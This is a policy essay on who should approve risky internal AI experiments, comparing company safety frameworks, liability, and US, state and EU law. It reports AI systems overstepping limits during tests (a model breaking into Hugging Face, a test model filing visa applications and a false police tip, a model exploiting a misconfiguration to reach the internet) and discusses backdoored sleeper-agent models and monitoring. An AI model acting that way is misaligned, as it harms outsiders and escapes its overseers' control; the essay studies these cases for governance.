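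### What the safety frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which predates the September guidelines, governs the most extreme dangers. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in at one company would fall far below that threshold.

It tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research that speeds up the development of better AI. For each, it sets two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter protections. A model is "High" if it greatly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help.

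A model at High needs strong security while OpenAI develops it, but most other protections are due only before public release. Hacking is an exception, because OpenAI must also have protections against a High model acting on its own against the company's intentions before using it internally on a large scale. At Critical, the framework requires protections during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. Until the company has worked out what protections would be good enough, it is supposed to halt further development.

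OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, studies the risk most closely and recommends which protections a model needs. The company's leadership then decides whether to accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

The stricter level came into use with Astra. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that this was its first model to reach Critical for hacking. In August, Constantin (2026) had already reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, suited the systems it was building.

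OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It uses a lower bar for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use, and it must record why, including what could later make that judgment wrong. This appears to be a limited form of internal approval, because the document covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

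Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started in 2023 with something close to prior authorization. The company promised not to train models beyond a given level of danger unless the matching protections were ready. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now commits to delay development only if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It reasoned that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

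The new version depends more on publication. Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report, which outside experts sometimes review. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" have the main role in decisions under the policy. The board oversees them, as does a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview went further than the policy's general commitments, but a company can drop a practice like this more quietly than it can drop a published rule.

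The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for several dangers, including hacking, weapons and AI research. Staff test models for signs that they are approaching a level. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before public release. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models with advanced AI research abilities. A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking abilities would not need a review before staff began using it.

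Companies have tended to loosen such commitments as competition has grown. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development as well as release. Anthropic's change is one example of loosening. Another is OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google has written that its adoption of its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar.

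A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a company that stops alone may lose influence over how others behave. But the clauses make internal approval least dependable when competition is strongest, which is also when people outside the company would most want somebody to say no.

### The hacking test under each company's rules

Suppose each company has trained a new model, and a few researchers want to run the hacking test on it over a weekend. The table shows where, between training and release, each company's public commitments require somebody to approve the next step. Companies may have stricter unpublished rules.

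| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Yes, from senior leaders with vetoes, under guidelines still taking effect | No general requirement for each run | No general requirement for each run |
| Run the hacking test with refusals off | No named approver, though monitoring and containment rules apply | No named approver | No named approver |
| Let large numbers of staff use the model | Yes, if it is High for hacking | Yes for Mythos Preview, from research leadership | Only if it reaches a level for AI research |
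| Release it to the public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Approval is missing at the step where the company deliberately makes the model less safe. This is partly because the frameworks impose duties once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and a company often learns that a model has reached that level by running the hacking test. The researchers may therefore finish the test before the rules that depend on its result apply.

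OpenAI has a partial answer, because it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It did so with Astra on August 7, more than three weeks before it announced a firm finding. From that day, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and the strictest security standard for Astra's work in research environments. Those rules would cover the weekend test, and they might well stop it if something went wrong. But the researchers would not need a named person to agree that the test was worth the risk.

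The September guidelines might apply to the test indirectly if the researchers retrained the model to remove its refusals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* counts such fine-tuning as development, so under its approach the company should be able to explain why it is safe enough. OpenAI's guidelines concern frontier reinforcement learning runs, so a short retraining job might not qualify.

A company could close this gap with fairly little work by asking for a safety case before reduced-safeguard tests as well. One case could cover a series of tests on the same machines, so most of the work would go into the first application. Researchers would need a new review if they brought in a stronger model or changed the network.

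### Whether the approvers can be independent

Everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI. The research head and the chief scientist are also responsible for producing the next model, so they review runs whose results they want. The head of safety has a different job but works for the same chief executive, who may also want the model.

In August, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to existing teams. In an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for hacking, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, the specialists can take their warnings to a manager who can veto training runs,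 but this arrangement also concentrates a good deal of responsibility in one executive.

Supporters of internal approval reply that people inside a company can still be independent enough to stop a bad experiment. If each reviewer has a veto, the company needs agreement from all of them, including the one with least to gain. A dissent report also creates a record, so executives could not easily claim after an accident that nobody had warned them. Knowing this might make them more careful.

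These protections work only if people can use them without damaging their careers. A chief executive who can replace the head of safety after a veto can in practice override it. The company could require the board's consent to remove or demote a reviewer. Similarly, the chief risk officer at large American banks reports to a committee of the board as well as to the chief executive. The dissenter should come from outside the training team's chain of command, and the team should not choose the dissenter.

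An internal audit team would check the reviewers. It belongs to the company but reports to the board, and it examines whether managers control risks as well as they claim. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued for such teams in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. He expected them to find weak risk management, give the board a more accurate picture than management might, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

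Auditors could pick 20 recent experiments at random and check whether each had a safety case before it began. They could check whether the training team had answered the dissent report or just thanked its author. They could also search the computing records for risky tests that never went to a reviewer, which reviewers might have no way of noticing. This is mostly review after the fact, so an audit would not prevent the first bad decision, but it would make it harder for a company to claim an approval process that it didn't follow.

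The further auditors are from the training team, the less they know about its models and machines, and that knowledge was the main reason for keeping approval within the company. Auditors who help design the containment may understand it very well, but they would then be auditing their own work.

OpenAI already has a body that could hold a veto over training runs and is more independent than the executives who hold it now. OpenAI (2025) said its board's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. Under the September guidelines, the committee should be able to read safety cases for training runs, but only executives can veto the runs.

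OpenAI's unusual ownership may give someone outside management a stronger claim to approve risky tests. When the company restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments about its safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, argues that the nonprofit behind OpenAI kept full control over these decisions, including how the company tests and supervises an unreleased model. If so, the nonprofit could insist on approving the riskiest tests without waiting for Congress. But its directors would still know that a refusal could put OpenAI behind its competitors.

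### Shared checkpoints between companies

OpenAI does not think internal rules are enough. In a statement on AI policy, it wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" and asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents.

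On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as people become more capable and safety methods improve. At each agreed threshold, a developer would have to show that its protections were adequate before going further.

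A shared stopping point is meant to help a cautious company that would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI had paused some training and evaluation of its strongest models to work on safety, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. If its rivals had to stop at the same point, a reviewer's veto would hold back the whole field, not only one company. Reviewers might then find it easier to use the vetoes in the September guidelines.

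*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains how the companies might decide when they have reached a checkpoint. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A lower score means better prediction and, very roughly, a more capable model. The company has decided to publish how its own scores have changed over time.

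Perplexity has an advantage over the capability thresholds in current frameworks because a company can measure it without asking the model to do anything dangerous. A checkpoint based on it could come before the hacking test. However, later training can make a model much better at hacking without much changing how well it predicts ordinary text. Switching off the model's refusals makes the test considerably riskier but might hardly affect perplexity. Companies would also need to use the same text and method for their scores to be comparable.

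OpenAI wants the first checkpoint to examine how well people can monitor a model. This is a sensible start because its own rules for pausing a run depend on monitors noticing trouble. But the proposal does not specify what score would trigger the check or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Two competing companies with the same evidence might therefore disagree about whether they could monitor a model.

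The companies also haven't agreed on who would review the evidence and who could order a pause. If each developer judged its own model, the checkpoints would be internal approval on a shared schedule. If an independent body decided, they would amount to outside permission, and the companies would have to show it the secrets that internal approval was supposed to protect.

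## The case for review after the fact

Outside permission and internal approval both require somebody to judge an experiment before it happens. Supporters of retrospective review doubt that anyone can do this well for new research. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that in May and August 2026, one of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. A committee writing an approval form in April 2026 would probably not have included a question about visas.

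If the committee had asked a broader question, such as whether the model could reach public websites at all, it would have held up many harmless experiments along with the dangerous ones, because a lot of ordinary research involves models that use the internet. If a company runs 1,000 experiments a year and one of them hurts somebody, prior authorization delays all 1,000, and the reviewers may still approve the harmful one.

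Review after the fact lets companies experiment freely but makes them report what goes wrong and pay for the harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful even if nobody has told it which precautions to take. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a similar argument from people who would regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, so that developers could experiment without burdensome licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third approach, with rules that cover large developers as organizations.

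The case for review after the fact depends on courts that can make companies pay and on officials who find out what happened, so it is not a case for leaving companies alone.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of preventing accidents to work out when this approach should succeed. Liability requires people who cause harm to compensate the victims afterward, while under safety regulation an authority sets rules that people must follow whether or not an accident happens. Shavell identified four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

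The company understands its own systems best, which mostly favors liability for the hacking test, because liability lets the company choose the precautions that suit those systems. But its advantage in knowledge is shrinking. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 assessments of models, some unreleased, and developers sometimes give it versions with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Some government staff therefore have experience with tests much like this one. And if neither the company nor the regulator understands a new danger, the company's better knowledge of its own network may not help much.

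Ability to pay favors regulation when an accident could cost more than the company owns, as supporters of outside permission point out.

The chance of a lawsuit is probably the weakest point in the case for reviewing AI experiments after the fact. A hospital whose records disappear may never learn that a model was responsible, let alone whose model it was. If the harm is small but spread over thousands of people, none of them may find it worthwhile to sue. And if a model helps somebody build a weapon years later, a court may not be able to trace the weapon to one experiment.

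Liability tends to cost less to administer than prior authorization when accidents are rare, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while a permission system has to process every application. However, one lawsuit over a complicated AI accident could cost more than many reviews.

Shavell thought that societies' actual choices between liability and regulation were broadly sensible, and that neither was always better. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that using both is generally better than using one, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. For example, a rule could require every hacking test to run on a sealed network, and liability would give the company a reason to fix a weakness that the rule's drafters had never heard of.

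### How much a company would spend on safety

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and removes a 0.1% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion in harm. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so it is well worth its price to society.

But a company worth $5 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is 0.1% of $5 billion, or $5 million. If it cares only about money, it will skip the precaution. A company worth over $1 trillion could pay for the whole accident, so it faces the full expected loss of $100 million and will buy the precaution. In this example, the precaution saves a company money on average only if the company is worth more than $10 billion.

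More generally, a company that looks only at its own finances will take a precaution if

cost < p × q × min(H, W)

where p is the chance of an accident that the precaution removes, q is the chance that a court would make the company pay, H is the harm and W is the company's worth. Society would want the precaution whenever the cost is less than p × H. The two tests agree only if the company is certain to pay and can afford to.

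The example so far assumes that victims always sue and win. If harm is so hard to trace that there is only a 5% chance of that, the trillion-dollar company's expected loss falls from $100 million to $5 million, and despite its wealth it skips the precaution, as the small company did. A wealthy company might also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, since courts usually treat the two as separate.

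Some accidents could do more damage than any company is worth. If a pandemic would do $10 trillion in harm, again with a 0.1% chance, the expected loss to society would be $10 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion would expect to lose only $1 billion. The company would still pay $10 million to prevent the pandemic, but it would not pay $2 billion, even though prevention would be worth five times that to society. Liability therefore works worst for the largest accidents, particularly when preventing them is expensive, and it might not work at all after a disaster that killed most people, because there might be no courts left.

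Mandatory insurance would help with the middle range, because an insurer would want to inspect the network before covering the test. If the insurer could refuse, this would come close to prior authorization. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages after a smaller accident, to make the company pay for the much larger one it had risked. The company would then pay before the catastrophe, while it still had money. However, the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, so a break-in that cost $1 million to clean up could hardly lead to a billion-dollar award.

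### What California and New York ask about internal work

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking them. It is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

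The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For internal use, the framework must cover the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

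Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't receive the underlying test data. The law also doesn't specify which changes to a model require a new summary before the next one is due. The hacking test might appear as a sentence in one of these documents, weeks after it ended.

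An accident during the test might never reach the state at all. The 15-day deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

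Stealing the weights is therefore not enough by itself. Neither is breaking into another company, unless somebody gets hurt or the model also deceives its developer as the last item describes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face, and these definitions explain why.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to file a required report, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the company's own published framework. Critics have already alleged a violation of the last kind. The framework requirement gives internal approval some legal force, since a company that promises a safety review and then skips it has broken the law. But the penalty is small. A company that broke its framework to avoid the $10 million precaution would pay at most $1 million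 for one violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, closely resembles SB 53 but normally gives a company less time to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state. According to Kwon and Casper, this will help officials identify the companies, but not the models inside them. Neither state can independently verify the information it receives.

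| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about internal work | Published framework and regular risk summaries | Published framework and regular risk summaries | Framework sent to the regulator; coverage of purely internal models is disputed |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
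| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Approval before an internal experiment | None | None | None for general-purpose models |

### Europe's research exemption

The European Union's penalties are high enough to affect the calculation in the worked example. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the strictest ones cover models that may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

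Companies that sign the Code send the EU's AI Office a general safety framework, and a detailed report on each model when they put it on the market. Kwon and Casper note that if a model stays inside the company, the regulator would mainly have the framework. The duty to report serious incidents is broader because it applies throughout a model's life. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore count if the Act applies to the model that did it.

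In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) says it is an open question whether the Act applies to a purely internal model. The Act applies when a company puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use, but the definition refers to own use "in the Union". A company that tests its model only in San Francisco could therefore say that it has done nothing in Europe. Pistillo also examines the rule that covers a system whose output people use in the Union. That rule might apply if an internal model writes code for a product on sale in Paris, but it would be much harder to apply to the results of a weekend hacking test.

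The Act's exemption for systems used solely for scientific research may not help a company much, because a model that helps researchers may also write commercial software. But a second exception covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The hacking test fits this exception quite well, so the Act probably would not apply to the test itself.

That second exception doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, for which the Act requires a form of prior authorization. A company that wants to test certain high-risk systems on the public, such as software for choosing job applicants, must first submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. These rules were written for planned trials of particular products.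 They don't cover a general-purpose model attacking practice machines, or an accidental escape, which no one would have planned.

### The White House's voluntary review

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary federal review that covers the release of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

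This happens somewhat earlier than a review before public release, but the company's staff may already have been using the model for weeks by then.

The order provides that nothing in the relevant section "shall be construed to authorize" a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, including for their development. An agency therefore can't cite that section as its authority to demand licenses. But agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, and Congress can still pass a new one. The clause is weaker than a ban on mandatory licensing, though people often describe the order as one. David Sacks and another White House official had pushed for language prohibiting mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

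Ten days later, on June 12, the government used one of those other powers. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In principle, this made a company get outside permission for some internal use of its models. But the rule controlled who could have the model, so a team of American citizens could have run the hacking test without asking anyone.

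Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got the go-ahead for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will hardly feel free to refuse such a request. The Center often criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point that companies are under pressure to comply.

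The better-documented evidence doesn't establish a general legal requirement for government review before major models launch, although CloudEagle's *US Commerce Department Now Requires National Security Review* (2026), from a software vendor, states that there is one. The executive order describes a voluntary review, and Mayer Brown calls the Commerce Department's export controls "company-specific". The department can still act quickly against a single company. S&P Global reported that an official told Congress that its letters to individual companies don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

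It is hard to be more definite because the White House has kept the details of its review secret. It announced in early August that the framework was final but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. Axios reported that companies saw the final version at a meeting where they could not copy it. One person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean".

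### Whether companies notice and tell

That framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and retrospective review can hardly work without one. The White House changed its position in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The leaders of its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders didn't mention any penalty for companies that fail to disclose.

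The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It plans to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks, but it didn't discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Even a strict duty to report has a serious weakness, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic's test model submitted its first visa application in May. The company discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. A 15-day or 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the four months before the company noticed. The harm was slight in this case, and officials processed none of the applications. A model that went unnoticed in a hospital's network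 for as long could have done a great deal of damage.

A company may also notice a problem and not report it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know which internal systems to examine, but could get it only by examining them. When a public product fails, customers complain and journalists investigate, but the only witnesses to a failed internal test may be the people who ran it.

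Supporters of retrospective review reply that audits and whistleblowers can fill these gaps. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could search for connections to addresses that no test was supposed to reach. A search in June might have found the first visa application before the model sent 19 more in August. But audits need complete records, and people can read only a small share of the sessions at a company that runs millions of them. Much of the search would have to be automated, with auditors checking whether the tools work.

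Whistleblowers help when somebody knows about a problem and managers would rather not report it. SB 53 forbids companies to punish certain employees for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without such duties who noticed a hole in the practice network might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to Kwon and Casper.

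California's officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. That list doesn't include the people whose computers a model broke into. If they never learn what happened, they can't sue, and the company has less reason to take care.

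Reporting and liability can also work against each other. A frank report is useful evidence for a victim's lawyer, so a company that expects to pay for everything it finds may not look very hard. American aviation deals with this by separating the two. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could cover the hacking test in which the model nearly got out of its practice network, while a company whose model had reached someone else's computers would still have to tell the owner and pay for the damage.

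## Which experiments would need approval

To approve the hacking test in advance, a regulator or a company needs a rule that distinguishes it from thousands of other jobs on the company's machines. Review after the fact also needs such a rule, to decide which experiments an auditor should look at. If the rule is too broad, researchers wait for permission to do harmless work, and reviewers with too many files stop reading them carefully. If it is too narrow, the dangerous experiment never reaches a reviewer.

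*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how such rules go wrong. Lawmakers often can't define what they want to prevent, so they regulate something easier to measure. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour stands in for "drive safely". It forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but everyone knows what it means, and that clarity is probably worth the errors.

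New technology can make the errors much worse. In 1992 Congress put royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court later held that an early MP3 player was exempt, which made the law nearly useless. According to the same article, Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 with a law on driverless cars that accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to replace it.

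### Six possible triggers

Belfield's proposal and SB 53 both set a computing-power threshold of 10^26 operations, which may already be too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. Belfield's preapproval would not have covered most of them.

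Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned of this in 2025. They pointed to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. They also said a rule about computing power would have to settle whether to count the work lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count the computing power another model used to write the training examples.

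Lowering the threshold would cover more strong models, but as computing gets cheaper it would also cover more ordinary ones. The US government had this problem when it restricted supercomputer exports in the 1990s. It raised its limit repeatedly, and by 2000 the limit was more than 400 times its 1991 level.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures the result of training instead of its size. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), objected that this number doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.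 Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues more generally that measures degrade once developers optimize for them.

A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, and METR found one in every company policy it studied for its original comparison. However, the company has to measure the capability first. A threshold can also miss danger that comes from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons working alongside a weaker model that has such knowledge.

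A rule requiring approval for experiments that remove safeguards would cover the hacking test. It would also cover a lot of harmless work, such as switching off the refusals of a weak old model. It might miss researchers who leave the refusals in place and write a prompt that gets around them.

Access to outside networks or real tools seems an obvious trigger for approval, because it lets a model harm strangers. But engineers can be wrong about what a model can reach. Lorica (2026) notes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September 2026 to get limited internet access. If an approval form had asked whether the model could reach the internet, an honest researcher might well have answered no.

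Researchers sometimes train a model to behave badly so that they can study the behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A rule could require approval for such work, but researchers can also produce bad behavior unintentionally. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, found that after extra training on examples of insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code.

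The last trigger is using a model to build its successor, which Amodei's waiting period targets. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks what would count as doing so. A programmer might use a coding agent to tidy up the training software, or the agent might run experiments and pick the best results itself. Most people would be quicker to require review for the second use than for the first, but a rule would need a clear boundary between them.

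### Five experiments compared

Suppose a company's best public model has already crossed thresholds for hacking and AI research. Its staff propose five experiments:

- a routine fine-tune, in which they train the public model a little more so that it writes shorter emails;
- a large training run for a new model, using more than 10^26 operations, on machines without internet access;
- the hacking test on another new model that nobody has yet tested, on a practice network they believe to be sealed;
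- a safety study in which they train a small, weak model to deceive its users;
- a research project in which several hundred copies of the public model look for better training methods, with internet access and permission to start small training runs.

The table applies each trigger literally. For computing power, it counts only what the experiment itself uses.

| Trigger | Routine fine-tune | Large training run | Hacking test | Small deceptive model | Hundreds of agents |
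|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No | Yes | No | No | No, unless their runs count together |
| Measured capability | Yes | Not until someone tests the model | Not the first time | No | Yes |
| Removed safeguards | No | No, there are none to remove yet | Yes | No | No |
| Outside network or real tools | No | No | No, on paper | No | Yes |
| Trained to behave badly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
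| Helps build a successor | Perhaps, if a model wrote the example emails | Yes, if models helped write the training code | No | No | Yes |

The triggers for capability, network access and building a successor would all require approval for the research agents. Only the rule on removed safeguards would require it for the hacking test. The capability trigger would require approval for the shorter emails but not for the first hacking test, which is backwards. The rule about bad behavior would require approval only for the small deceptive model, which is probably one of the two safest experiments on the list.

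The triggers select different experiments partly because they track different harms. Computing power is a rough guide to how much a thief would gain by stealing the weights, while network access affects how far a misbehaving model could get. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that policymakers do better the more precisely they identify a harm. That favors several narrow triggers over a single broad one.

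A category that seems sensible can still leave out risky work, as OpenAI learned in 2026. It had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every other use of models with tools. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. OpenAI then extended its monitoring and required its strictest security for all work related to hacking, regardless of the model. These rules govern monitoring and security, but an approval rule could also consider a model's strength, tools and task together.

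### When the test is the dangerous part

A company finds out whether a model can break into well-defended systems largely by letting it try. If the company needs approval only to test models that have already shown this ability, it can run the first test without approval, when it knows least about the model. The July break-in happened during tests of this kind. OpenAI meant to measure how well the models could hack and had not told them to target Hugging Face.

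Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear mostly during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also point out that a company has less reason to look for a dangerous ability if finding it brings new legal duties.

One solution is to presume that every new frontier model is dangerous until tests show otherwise, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The company then has a reason to test, because testing is the only way to get the restrictions lifted. It could start with written questions about hacking, then move to a single machine with no network connection, and use the realistic practice network only after a reviewer had seen the earlier results. OpenAI did something similar with training in August, when it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to check the model's behavior and the company's safeguards.

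A good test result shouldn't end the presumption too easily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the failures.

A company can also be tempted to set the criteria for passing a test after seeing the results. The critical post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* asks companies to publish their criteria before they decide whether a model meets them. This would help internal reviewers as much as regulators, since either could hold the testing team to the published criteria.

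### Tiered review

Proposals for committee approval cover only some of the jobs run on a company's computers. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) observe in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. They want evaluations of AI models to concentrate on harms as large as a pandemic. Ethics boards for human research already sort studies into tiers, and pathogen rules single out certain categories of experiment.

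A similar system for AI could exempt most work with weak models that have no outside access, and minor changes to a model already on sale that leave its safeguards in place. Researchers doing somewhat riskier work, such as training even a weak model to behave badly, could begin once they certified that they met standard conditions, for example a sealed network and live monitoring. A single reviewer would handle cases that didn't meet these conditions. A full panel would review the few experiments that combined a strong or untested model with removed safeguards, outside access or the power to change other models' training. Very large training runs would also go to the panel, because the danger of theft doesn't depend on the model having tools.

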